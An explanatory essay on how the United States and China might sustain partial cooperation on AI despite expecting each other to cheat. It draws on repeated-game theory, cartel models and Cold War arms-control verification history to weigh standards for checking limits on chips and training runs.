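# Partial cooperation on AI between rivals who expect each other to cheat

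## Why a promise on AI between rivals is hard to check and hard to keep

The United States and China compete to lead the world in artificial intelligence, and in the autumn of 2026 they announced a few limited understandings about its dangers. They agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same months, each accused the other of bad faith. The NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). China's foreign ministry complained that new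 American limits on chips went against what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

Two rival governments could both gain from restraint on AI. A military accident would hurt both, and so would a race in which neither stops to test what it builds. But each expects the other to break its word when it benefits from doing so, no court has authority over them, and neither can fully check what the other's laboratories are doing. The most they can hope for in the near term is partial cooperation, in which they show restraint on some matters, or to some degree, while the rivalry and some cheating continue. Cheating, which game theorists call defection, means breaking an agreement or failing to reciprocate the other side's restraint.

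### What rivals could promise, and what each could see

The least demanding promise is for one government to tell the other when an AI system has malfunctioned badly or done something that might look like an attack. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes Bessent's plans before the November summit, which combined such an alert channel with an exchange of testing methods. A promise of human control goes a little further. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made one for nuclear weapons in Lima in 2024, which GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* covers. The 2026 understanding extends the idea to major military action in general.

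Other promises would cover the development of AI itself. Governments could give advance notice of large training runs, the weeks or months of computation in which developers build a model, much as some states announce missile tests. They could cap the computing power that a single run, or a whole country, may use. Or they could agree to pause for a set time, building nothing more capable. Stricter promises usually offer more to both sides if both keep them, but also more to a side that secretly breaks them.

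The physical side of AI is the easiest for an outsider to see. Advanced chips come from a handful of factories. A data centre that can train a leading model fills large buildings, draws as much electricity as a town, and needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. But knowing where a chip is does not show who is using it. According to Xinhua, the US government justified its November rule by the risk that chips would reach China illegally through Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, and the rule also targets Chinese customers who rent computing power in data centres abroad.

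Outsiders can see very little of what happens inside the building. A satellite cannot detect a new algorithm that halves the computing power needed for a given result. The same chips can run a customer-service chatbot and a targeting system on the same day, and engineers can adapt a model built for one purpose to another. Human control is even harder to observe, because it depends on what an officer does between receiving a machine's recommendation and giving an order, in a room closed to foreigners. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) noted that neither government had explained how the November pledge would work.

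Specialists have proposed verification methods that would narrow these gaps, but a method that works one year may not work the next. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1960, reprinted 2005), describes how this happened in the talks on banning nuclear tests. Between one conference and the next, somebody discovered facts or ideas that made a ban look much harder to police. One was "decoupling", which muffles an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Schelling expected similar surprises in every negotiation of this kind. AI changes faster than bomb design did, so negotiators on AI have more reason to expect such surprises.

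### The prisoner's dilemma

Even if checking were easy, a promise would still be hard to keep. Game theorists explain why with the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which police tempt two suspects to inform on each other. In the version below, two governments, A and B, each decide whether to keep to a limit on AI or cheat. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

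| | B keeps to the limit | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the limit | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A cheats | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B keeps to the limit, A gets 3 by cheating and 2 by complying. If B cheats, A gets 0 by cheating and −1 by complying. A does better by cheating in both cases, and the same reasoning holds for B. So both cheat and get 0 each in the open race that follows, although each would have got 2 if both had complied.

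The numbers are invented, and when the two sides meet only once, only their order matters. The political scientist Kenneth Oye, in *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy*, showed how other orders change the problem ("anarchy" means the absence of a common government). If each side prefers mutual restraint to cheating alone, they are in a stag hunt, where the one obstacle is fear that the other will not cooperate, and reassurance may be enough. If instead an open race is the worst outcome for each side, worse even than being the only one to hold back, they are in a game of chicken. Someone who believes that an unrestrained race would end in catastrophe for everybody would see AI as a game of chicken.

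In deadlock, at least one side prefers the race to mutual restraint, so no agreement on restraint can help both, however good the inspectors. Oye relayed a warning that analysts who see a conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why a common interest went unrealised. The warning applies to AI. AsiaOne reported that Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and a government that thinks this way may well prefer racing over accepting an equal limit on computing power. It can still prefer a working hotline to none. A government's preferences may differ in this way from one promise to the next, and partial cooperation depends on that difference.

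### The shadow of the future

Governments usually deal with each other repeatedly. If they face the same choice every year, or with every new generation of models, a side that cheats now can lose the other's restraint later. How much this loss matters depends on the shadow of the future, the weight that later gains and losses carry in a decision today. Economists measure it with the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. A gain one round from now counts δ times as much as the same gain now. A government that needs results before an election, or doubts that the relationship will last, has a low δ.

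Take the simplest arrangement. Each side complies until it sees the other cheat, after which it never complies again, and for the moment suppose that cheating is always visible. Lasting restraint is then worth

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

A side that cheats gets 3 at once and 0 from then on. Continued restraint is worth 2/(1 − δ), so it is at least as good as cheating when δ is at least 1/3. At δ = 0.9, the value used with the standard example from here on, restraint is worth 20 and cheating 3. Each side only has to believe that the other will stop cooperating if cheated, which doesn't require trust. That belief is reasonable because racing (0) is better than restraint (−1) against a rival who has gone back to racing.

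When the game is repeated, the size of the payoffs also matters. At δ = 0.9 the promise holds as long as cheating alone brings no more than 20, and a violation worth more than that would be tempting even if the other side noticed it immediately. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, listed the conditions that favour cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma: exploiting the other side gains little, being exploited costs little, mutual cooperation brings much, an open contest is costly, and each expects the other to cooperate. The cost of being exploited, −1 in the example, matters when a government is unsure what its rival will do, which for AI is nearly always. It is left out of the calculation for δ, which compares only a would-be cheater's own options.

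In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, Axelrod and Keohane (1985) drew lessons from the studies of cooperation between states that Oye's essay introduced. They traced much of the cooperation and discord in world politics to how far the parties' interests coincide, how much future dealings matter to them, and how many players there are. The United States and China are fairly well placed on the number of players, since two governments can watch each other more easily than twenty can, but private companies do much of the work that an agreement would have to cover.

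*Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* adds a caution that applies to late 2026. Whether reciprocity succeeds depends on how issues are linked and on the institutions in which the parties negotiate, and perceptions are "often decisive". Bessent insisted that the pledge on military AI had nothing to do with competition, but Beijing's complaint about chips did not separate security from trade. When two governments disagree about what a bargain covers, one can see a breach where the other sees ordinary policy, even if neither has cheated under its own understanding of the terms.

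### When the signs are unreliable

All of this assumed that each side knows what the other did. Oye held that reciprocity requires both this knowledge and the ability to respond in kind. In AI, each side has only unreliable evidence of the other's actions, a problem economists call imperfect monitoring. A violation may go unnoticed, or a false alarm may suggest cheating when the other side has complied.

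The threat of ending cooperation is weaker when some violations go undetected. In the standard example, one round of cheating brings an extra gain of 1, and a cheater who is caught loses the rest of the relationship, worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 today. If observers catch only half of all violations, the expected loss drops to 9, which is still far more than the gain. The loss is this low only if the victim does not notice the damage itself, which is plausible for AI because a rival's secret lead might come to light only years later.

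False alarms do a different kind of harm, because they destroy agreements that both sides are keeping. Suppose that in every round there is a 10% chance of one, and that it ends cooperation for good. The value of the agreement, V, is then 2 for the present round plus a discounted 90% chance of carrying on:

V = 2 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, so V ≈ 10.5.

The agreement has lost almost half its value, and on average it collapses after ten rounds even if nobody cheats. Deterrence is also weaker. With both faults together, a cheater runs a 50% risk of losing the relationship, but a complier already runs a 10% risk. Cheating therefore adds only 40 percentage points of risk to a future now worth about 9.5, so the expected penalty is roughly 3.8, down from 18. Complying is still the better choice in this example, but it would not be if the prize for cheating were larger or the detector were worse.

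A government can miss fewer violations by accepting more false accusations, or the reverse. If it treats every unexplained rise in a data centre's power use as a violation, it will miss less cheating but accuse the innocent more often. Nobody knows how often either error would occur under a limit on AI, and the two sides could easily hold different beliefs about it.

Even with better sensors, a government may not know who was responsible for a violation. It may have been ordered from the top, happened by accident, or been the work of a company or military unit acting without permission. American accusations of "distillation", the training of one model on the outputs of another, show how hard this is to settle even for intelligence services. The NSA, CISA and FBI named the companies, the routes they used and the models they copied, but said only that the firms had acted "likely with Chinese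 government awareness", which does not mean the government ordered it. The alleged conduct broke private companies' terms of use rather than an agreement between governments, but the same question would arise under an AI treaty. Punishing Beijing for a firm's decision would deter further violations only if Beijing could have stopped the firm.

### Cooperation between potential enemies

A government that says it expects cheating may mean that its rival will violate every limit in every round, or only that it will cheat sometimes. If the rival always cheats, restraint brings −1 each round and racing brings 0, so no agreement is worth having. If the rival cheats in one round out of five, restraint yields an average of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.4 a round, much better than the 0 from racing. Restraint stays better until the rival cheats in two rounds out of three. This comparison assumes that the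 victim loses no more than 1 from each violation, and it leaves out whether tolerance would encourage more cheating.

The strategists who founded the modern study of arms control started from the milder expectation. Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that "our military relation with potential enemies is not one of pure conflict and opposition", a line highlighted by the blog Arms Control Wonk (2019). They used "arms control" to mean military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, limit its scope and violence if it came, and reduce the costs of preparing for it. This did not require disarmament, and Schelling's article of the same year, *The Future of Arms Control*, left open whether the level of armament would have to fall.

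Schelling wrote in 1960 that this common interest "does not depend on trust and good faith". He thought that pretending to trust each other might even stop the two sides from seeing what they had in common, above all the wish to avoid a war that began with a false alarm, a panic or a loss of control. His example of restraint under distrust was the pause in nuclear testing then in force. It had no signed text and no inspection, and he conceded that the most easily disguised tests might have gone on. Each side held back because it expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, after nearly three years, so the pause can be cited both for and against such arrangements.

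Applied to AI, the disagreement has produced five positions on what a government should do.

- It should refuse any limit that it cannot verify in time, because a single hidden violation might win a decisive advantage before it could respond.
- It can accept limits under which some cheating goes unseen, because even a moderate chance of discovery deters a rival who values the years ahead.
- It should start with small promises and leave room to adjust them, as firms do in informal contracts that no court enforces and that both keep for the sake of future business.
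- It should agree only on what neither side gains by breaking, such as hotlines and other measures against accidents and misreadings.
- It should distrust limited deals as such, because the side that keeps its word falls behind while the side that cheats moves ahead under cover of the agreement.

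## The case for refusing any limit that cannot be verified in time

Discovering a violation does not undo it, so a government that catches its rival cheating still has to respond, and it may be too slow or too divided to do so. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this point for the RAND Corporation in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) and developed it in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?" (January 1961). He argued that the risk of discovery deters a government from cheating only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains.

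*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reports that Iklé considered the possible consequences of a detected violation and found most of them weak. People around the world soon forget a violation. Sanctions are hard to keep up because the injured government may have more important business with the violator. It can take "restorative" military measures to regain the position it would have had without the agreement, but the violator may then conclude that cheating carries no risk, which Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He expected more from punitive measures that go beyond restoration, but the injured country would have to spend more on defence and risk a sharper arms race.

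The strength of his objection to restorative measures depends on how much the violator valued the agreement. In the standard example, a cheater loses 18 by going back to the race, so restoration is a heavy punishment. Restoration does not punish a government that signed mainly for the chance to cheat, or one that expects to win the race. The case for refusal assumes that the rival may be such a government and that nobody can tell in advance.

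A response must also come within the response window, which is the time between the start of a violation and the moment when a response would come too late. Suppose that a secret training run takes six months and leaves the violator permanently ahead. If inspectors notice it in the fourth month and the injured government needs three more months to agree on what to do, the response will come after the run has finished, and the agreement will fail even though the inspectors did their job. A violation that wins a decisive advantage before the other side can respond is called a breakout. Where breakout is possible, a government cannot learn from its first mistake, which is the best reason for insisting on a high standard before signing.

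### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

American presidents and negotiators turned this concern with timing into a standard. Richard Nixon set out his terms in a 1969 letter to his negotiator Gerard Smith (*Letter From President Nixon*), before the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union. He would accept limits on American forces only if the United States could detect Soviet violations "in sufficient time to protect our security interests". He would tolerate a "reasonable" margin of uncertainty, and he would decide what was reasonable. He also wanted evidence of both Soviet compliance and violations that he could show to the public, because he feared years of quarrelling at home over whether Moscow was cheating.

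The 1970s standard was called "adequate" verification, although Nixon's letter did not use the word. *SALT II* (Milburn and Watman, 1979), a paper for a mock Senate hearing, defined it as enough verification to make timely discovery likely and so deter a significant violation. Small breaches did not matter. Milburn and Watman noted that a new missile had to pass through development, testing, production and deployment. Even if American sensors had only a 50% chance of noticing each stage, the chance of missing all four was 0.5⁴, or about 6%. This calculation treats the stages as independent, but a government that can hide one may be good at hiding the rest. It also assumes there is time to detect a violation. Milburn and Watman estimated that a major weapons programme took ten years or more, whereas an AI training run takes weeks or months.

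In the 1980s the Reagan administration spoke of "effective" verification. *FMCT Verification* (Ford, 2009) quotes the definition given by Paul Nitze, who negotiated for the United States on intermediate-range missiles. Under this definition, the United States had to detect any militarily significant violation of the limits early enough to respond and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". Secretary of State James Baker later added that the United States should be able to detect patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

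Nitze's wording is close to Nixon's. The two standards differed mainly in how much cheating counted as significant, as Allan Krass argued in his 1985 study of verification for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). People who spoke of adequacy thought a few more warheads changed nothing when both sides had thousands, while people who spoke of effectiveness saw value in even a small lead. Krass concluded that many arguments about verification were really about military doctrine. He thought the only workable standard was to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond.

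The size of a significant violation also depends on the limit itself. Ford reckoned that if China had 200 to 300 warheads, secretly gathering material for 30 more would not overturn the strategic balance. A single hidden bomb would overturn it in a world that had abolished nuclear weapons. A limit on AI could resemble either case. If the two sides are close and progress is gradual, one extra training run may matter little. If the next model could speed up all later research, one run might matter as much as the single bomb. A government holding to either standard would then need nearly perfect verification.

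### How inspectors could check a limit on AI

The most detailed proposals start with chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered how the United States and China could verify a limit on the computing power used for training. Each government would declare its data centres, and inspectors would visit them, count the chips and install cameras to check that none left. Future chips could confirm their own location, for example by answering signals from servers around the world, because the delay in a reply limits how far away the chip can be. Scher and Thiergart preferred to track chips from the factory rather than search for secret buildings, because few companies make the chips and many smaller sites can work together as one large one.

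The inspectors would then need to know what the chips had been doing. A data centre could record every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample on computers that both sides trust to check that the results match the records. The operator would then show that too few chip-hours were left over for a forbidden run. A centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If checked records account for 95% of them, 360,000 remain, far too few for a run that needs 5 million. But a country with twenty such centres would have 7.2 million unexplained chip-hours in total, more than the run needs. Scher and Thiergart warned that inspectors might have to watch even fairly small centres.

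Another option is to restrict what the hardware can do. Chips must exchange far more data to train a model together than to answer users' questions, so a narrow connection between groups of chips would make training inefficient while still allowing them to answer questions. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably do this with minor changes to existing technology, and without seeing any code.

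Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, described a more ambitious device, a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could report on what the chip had done or stop it from breaking agreed rules, and the device would disable itself if anyone tampered with it. But the country that designs the processor could leave itself a secret way in. To guard against this, Aarne and Petrie suggested either a joint design in which each side has to justify every choice, or two processors, one from each bloc, whose outputs must match before the chip will run.

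Aarne and Petrie also proposed taking apart one finished device in every thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. For 100 devices it would be under 10%. Secretly training a large model would take many compromised chips, so sampling would help detect that. But they acknowledged that stealing a finished model might take only one. Sampling would almost certainly miss it, so their other safeguards, such as guarded factories and random allocation of chips to customers, would have to prevent the theft.

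Both pairs of researchers were optimistic about what was possible but acknowledged gaps. Scher and Thiergart judged that governments could probably verify many agreements on AI, even if they had to do so very soon. They also said that most of the methods they described would take years of research, that a computing centre trusted by both sides was "a tall order", and that better algorithms would weaken any limit on computing power. Aarne and Petrie expected some unregistered chips to remain outside the system. They relied on national intelligence agencies to look for violations and assumed that governments could deter whatever attacks they could detect, which is the assumption Iklé questioned.

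A verified pause, such as the one in Plan A from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would be especially hard to check with these methods. A complete ban is generally easier to check than a numerical limit, because any sign of the activity is a violation. Krass made this point about the proposed freeze on nuclear weapons, but added that the advantage disappears once the freeze allows exceptions, such as replacing old weapons. A pause on training that lets data centres keep serving existing models has such an exception, so inspectors must still work out what the chips are running. Scher and Thiergart also expected large training runs to take place in a few big data centres while they were legal, but to be hidden if governments banned them.

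### When inspection is itself a threat

While the technical tools are missing, inspectors can often compensate with more access. Scher and Thiergart found this somewhat reassuring, but access is what governments are least willing to give. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argued that this reluctance, more than the difficulty of detecting weapons, explains why states so seldom limit them. A state can always prove its compliance by letting its rival look everywhere, but this may show the rival where to strike.

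In their model, state B could arm in secret, and state A could respond by attacking or by arming too. In each round, secret arming costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. A notices the attempt with probability τ, which rises if B admits inspectors. A deal has to meet two conditions. The transparency requirement is that B must not gain by cheating:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

Here N is what B can expect once it has armed, P is what it can expect if A catches and punishes it, and S is how much better off the two sides are together under the deal than after it collapses. The left-hand side is the largest reward A can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that B loses that reward if it cheats, either because inspectors notice or because the new weapons become obvious. The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat.

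The security requirement is that neither side should prefer to abandon the deal openly:

1 + δX(τ) − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

X(τ) is what A could get by attacking or racing with what it has learned from inspections. C is what B can expect if it expels the inspectors and then fails to arm. The 1 stands for the present round, and the right-hand side is everything the two sides have to share over time. That total must be large enough to keep A from exploiting what it has learned and B from expelling the inspectors.

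The transparency requirement sets a minimum for τ and the security requirement sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of monitoring can support an agreement. Suppose, in a variation on the standard example, that cheating alone yields 10 instead of 3, which is 8 more per round than compliance. A cheater who is caught loses 18, so inspectors must catch at least 8/18 of violations, or 44%. Suppose also that inspections reveal secrets, and that A could end the deal and use them for a one-time gain of 30 times the detection rate. Staying in the deal is worth 20 to A, so it will stay if the rate is at most 20/30, or 67%. Any rate from 44% to 67% therefore supports an agreement. If the secrets are worth twice as much, the maximum falls to 33%, which is below the 44% minimum, so no agreement is possible.

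In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, the two sides could always make a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, one side would see the other start to arm and respond as fast as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by signing. Supporters of refusal have reason to doubt that the response would be as fast, because a government that has paused its own AI programme may need months to restart it. If so, even perfect monitoring may not be enough. The Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* warned of a related danger, that a government with too much faith in weak verification will neglect its other defences.

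Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on three historical cases. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the yard. They could not agree on aircraft, because a factory for civilian planes could soon switch to making bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but Britain did not want anyone to see how low its military stocks had fallen. In Iraq after 1991, the office responsible for hiding weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Iraq obstructed inspectors even after it had suspended the programmes, and American officials took the obstruction as proof of guilt. A government that shuts inspectors out of an AI data centre may likewise be hiding something legal.

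The third case, the Cold War, includes a success. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not tolerate Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty allowed less intrusive inspections. At one Soviet factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type but revealed no technical details of the others. American officials accepted this arrangement knowing that the Soviet Union could hide some violations. Better inspection methods were probably not the only reason for the agreement, because the Soviet leadership had also changed between the two rounds. Still, the sensor is the best precedent for the hardware that Aarne and Petrie want, because it gave inspectors the one fact they needed without exposing the secrets around it.

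### How fear of spying and demands for proof reinforce each other

With AI, the facts needed to verify a limit are hard to separate from secrets. Daley (2026) made this point in *Proving the Negative*, drawing on work by Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe on what makes a technology easy to limit. Limits are easier when military uses look different from civilian ones and when the technology is not widely used in ordinary industry. Missile silos meet both conditions. Biotechnology is hard to limit because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Daley placed the large computing clusters used for AI in between, because outsiders can see the buildings but not what the chips are doing.

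Daley considered an agreement less demanding than a cap, under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them. Even this agreement would require information on how many chips a cluster has, how they are connected and how busy they are. A rival could use this data to work out how fast the country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks lie. It could also store the data and analyse them again later with better AI.

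He argued that these difficulties make one another worse. A government that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement cite that doubt to demand more proof, which requires more access and increases the fear of espionage. Better technology doesn't necessarily help, because tools that are better at finding violations usually reveal more secrets too.

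Krass describes a similar case from the 1970s in his chapter *Technology and politics*. American antennas picked up the signals that Soviet missiles sent back during test flights. The Americans used them to measure how much weight a missile could carry, which the second SALT treaty limited. The signals also helped to show how accurate the missile was, which the treaty did not limit but war planners badly wanted to know. When Moscow learned how much the Americans were picking up, it began to encrypt the signals. Ronald Reagan later listed the encryption among alleged Soviet violations.

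Daley did not measure how strong this feedback is, and the 1987 missile treaty shows that governments can escape it if both reduce their demands. He proposed that monitoring systems let the inspected side check what the inspectors have collected and kept, and that both sides test possible methods together before their positions harden. He expected these steps to slow the feedback but not stop it.

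### Three inspections or seven

A government that wants to refuse inadequate verification has to decide what is adequate, and experts cannot settle that for it. During the nuclear test ban talks, for example, seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the West wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors on Soviet territory. In 1960 Moscow offered three inspections a year and the United States suggested 20, according to Time's *world test ban chronology*. Moscow withdrew the idea in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in spies.

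The number of yearly inspections the United States asked for then kept falling. Kennedy told Khrushchev in a letter that it had dropped from between 12 and 20 to between 8 and 10. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator had mentioned between two and four, which the negotiator denied. By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven and the Soviet Union was offering two or three. In a joint message with Britain, quoted in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, the United States said that the remaining difference "should not be impossible to resolve". *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report from April 1963, said the two Western governments had offered to spread about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year.

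Khrushchev ended the bargaining on 15 July by telling the American and British envoys that he would not allow any inspections, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* records. The governments instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they didn't need inspectors, and continued testing underground.

Better detection may explain part of the fall from 20 inspections to seven, but no instrument could show that seven were enough and three were not. Officials in the Kennedy administration disagreed about the right number, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Daley called both figures political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work, and Khrushchev's withdrawal suggests that he might have rejected any figure by then. But a government that opposed a test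 ban for other reasons could have asked for 20 inspections and blamed the failure on verification. A government that opposed limits on AI could use a strict verification standard in the same way.

### What refusal gives up

The case for refusal still allows some agreements with a rival. A hotline needs no inspectors, and governments can often choose limits they are able to check. The first SALT agreement limited missile launchers rather than missiles or warheads partly because launchers were easier to monitor, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) noted. The same reasoning would favour limits on chips and large data centres over limits on algorithms or military uses of AI.

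A government that refuses every limit it cannot verify in time also gives up information. Inspections and declarations show what a rival is doing even when they cannot prove full compliance. A speaker at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in the 116th Congress (2019–2021) argued that much of the value of arms control came from what it revealed about Russian activities, and that violations of a missile treaty were easier to expose and reverse by staying in the treaty than by leaving it.

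Refusal also gives up restraint that is worth having despite some cheating. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) advised American officials to admit when they could not verify an agreement effectively, and added that the United States could still sign if the agreement served its interests. The earlier example of a rival that cheats in one round out of five assumed a loss of 1 from each violation. With a loss of L, restraint brings an average of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × L a round, which is less than the 0 from racing only when L is more than 8. If each hidden violation would cause a loss of less than 8, a government does better to sign the agreement and tolerate some cheating than to refuse it.

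## The case that cheating seen only some of the time can still be deterred

A government that tolerates some cheating may encourage more of it, because a rival chooses how much to cheat and will cheat less if it expects cheating to leave it worse off. Economists have studied how partners who cannot see each other's actions create that expectation, and some of their results are encouraging for limits on AI that inspectors could only partly check.

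Much of this work began with cartels. Firms in a cartel agree to limit output to keep prices high, but each can earn more by secretly selling above its share. Cartels are usually illegal, so no court will enforce the agreement, and the firms are in much the same position as two rival governments.

### Price wars in which nobody has cheated

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members see the market price but not each other's output. A low price may mean that a firm has oversold, or only that customers bought less. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price and hold back output while the market price stays above it. When the price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time, whatever prices do in the meantime, and then hold back again. A firm that oversells earns more today but makes a return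 to competition more likely, and if that period is long enough, the firm can expect to lose more than it gains.

No firm in the model ever oversells, because overselling is unprofitable. The firms know that every price war follows a chance fall in demand, but they fight it anyway. If they ignored low prices, a firm could oversell without starting a price war, and restraint would no longer be in its interest. A firm also gains nothing by sitting out the war, because competing is the best response once its competitors have stopped holding back.

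Economists had usually taken a sharp fall and recovery in prices as a sign that a cartel had collapsed and formed again. Green and Porter showed that a stable cartel could produce the same pattern. They thought American railways in the 1880s were an example. Porter's estimates for the railways were close to the values in an illustrative case where a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks. Green and Porter called this presumptive evidence and admitted that their assumptions were restrictive. If their model applies to governments, a period of renewed racing would not prove that a limit on AI had failed, provided both sides returned to it afterwards.

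### How long the punishment has to last

Suppose that two governments see the same alarm at the end of each round, perhaps a finding by a joint team of inspectors. It sounds with probability p = 0.1 if both have complied and q = 0.5 if one has cheated. After an alarm, both race for T rounds and then return to restraint. The value of the agreement, V, is 2 for the present round, plus a discounted 90% chance of carrying on, plus a discounted 10% chance of starting again after T rounds of racing, which bring 0:

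V = 2 + δ(1 − p)V + pδ^(T+1)V, so V = 2/(1 − δ(1 − p) − pδ^(T+1)).

A government that cheats for one round gains 1 at once. It also raises the chance of an alarm by q − p, and each alarm makes it wait T more rounds for V. Compliance is at least as good as cheating when the expected penalty covers the gain:

δ(q − p)(1 − δ^T)V ≥ 1.

With δ = 0.9, the results are as follows. The average payoff gives later rounds less weight, as δ requires.

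| Rounds of racing after an alarm | Expected penalty for cheating once | Average payoff per round if both comply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 2.15 | 1.46 |
| Permanent | 3.79 | 1.05 |

One round of racing is too short to deter cheating, because the penalty of 0.66 is less than the gain of 1. Both sides would cheat, so they could never get the 1.83. Two rounds are enough, even though the alarm misses half of all violations. The average payoff is then 1.71, compared with 2 under perfect monitoring and 1.05 if the first alarm ends cooperation for good. In the long run, the two governments spend about one round in six racing, although neither has cheated.

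A bigger temptation requires a longer punishment. If being the only side to cheat brought 4 instead of 3, the punishing race would have to last five rounds. If it brought more than about 5.8, even permanent punishment would not deter cheating. When cheating was always visible, the same agreement could hold with a payoff of up to 20.

The quality of the alarm matters just as much. If q falls to 0.2, so that cheating only doubles the chance of an alarm, the expected penalty is at most 0.95 and no length of punishment deters cheating. Slightly more patient governments, with δ = 0.91, could barely sustain an agreement by threatening to end it permanently, but their average payoff would be about 1, half the value of restraint.

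Two governments could also reduce the temptation to cheat by agreeing to a looser limit. Green and Porter reported that the best cartel of this kind gives up some profit in normal times to make price wars rarer and shorter. Suppose a looser limit on AI is worth 1.9 to each side instead of 2, but halves the gain from cheating to 0.5. One round of racing after an alarm is then enough to deter cheating, and the average payoff is 1.74, slightly higher than under the stricter limit. Partial cooperation may therefore be the better choice even for governments that would both prefer full restraint if they could see everything.

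The scheme answers part of Iklé's objection that governments respond weakly to violations. Once an alarm sounds, each side expects the other to race and does better by racing too, so neither needs much resolve to respond. But leaders would have to explain at home why they were punishing a rival that had probably complied, and they might not be sure that it had. If they think the rival cheats in one round out of five, they should expect a little more than half of alarms to reflect actual cheating. Officials could then make a respectable case either for ending the agreement or for ignoring the alarm, and either response would undermine the scheme.

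### What better evidence is worth

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5—6*, from a course at MIT, used the same payoffs as the standard example to find the best that two players can do if they always switch between restraint and racing together. With the alarm above, the highest average payoff is

2 − p/(q − p) = 2 − 0.1/0.4 = 1.75.

The players reach this payoff with a public lottery. After an alarm, they keep cooperating with a probability of 84% and otherwise race forever. Racing for two rounds after every alarm yields nearly as much, 1.71, without a lottery.

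The discount factor does not appear in the formula, so once governments are patient enough to cooperate at all, more patience does not raise the best average payoff. This is because more patient governments can punish less often but lose more each time they do. Better evidence does raise the payoff. Cutting false alarms from 10% to 5% would increase it from 1.75 to 1.89, and so would raising detection from 50% to 100% while false alarms stayed at 10%. The American debate about "adequate" and "effective" verification was mostly about missed violations, but in this example halving false alarms helps just as much as eliminating missed violations.

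Evidence also comes in different strengths, and governments can choose how much of it to act on. Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, showed how to find the best possible agreements by solving a series of one-round problems. Their "bang-bang" result is that after each round the players need only choose between extremes. If they treat each other alike, they either restart the best arrangement available or begin the worst. The result requires a finely graded public signal, or a public lottery to stand in for one. David Pearce's intuition, from a 1992 passage quoted in the blog post *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010), is that milder punishments have to cover more cases to deter as much, and the added cases are less useful for telling good behaviour from bad.

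Suppose that when both governments comply, one alarm in ten is strong, such as a photograph of an undeclared data centre, and the rest are weak. Strong alarms then occur in 1% of rounds. If one government cheats, suppose strong alarms occur in 20% of rounds and weak alarms in 30%. The governments can ignore weak alarms and still deter cheating, provided they race for four rounds after a strong one. Their average payoff is then 1.94, well above the 1.71 from racing for two rounds after every alarm.

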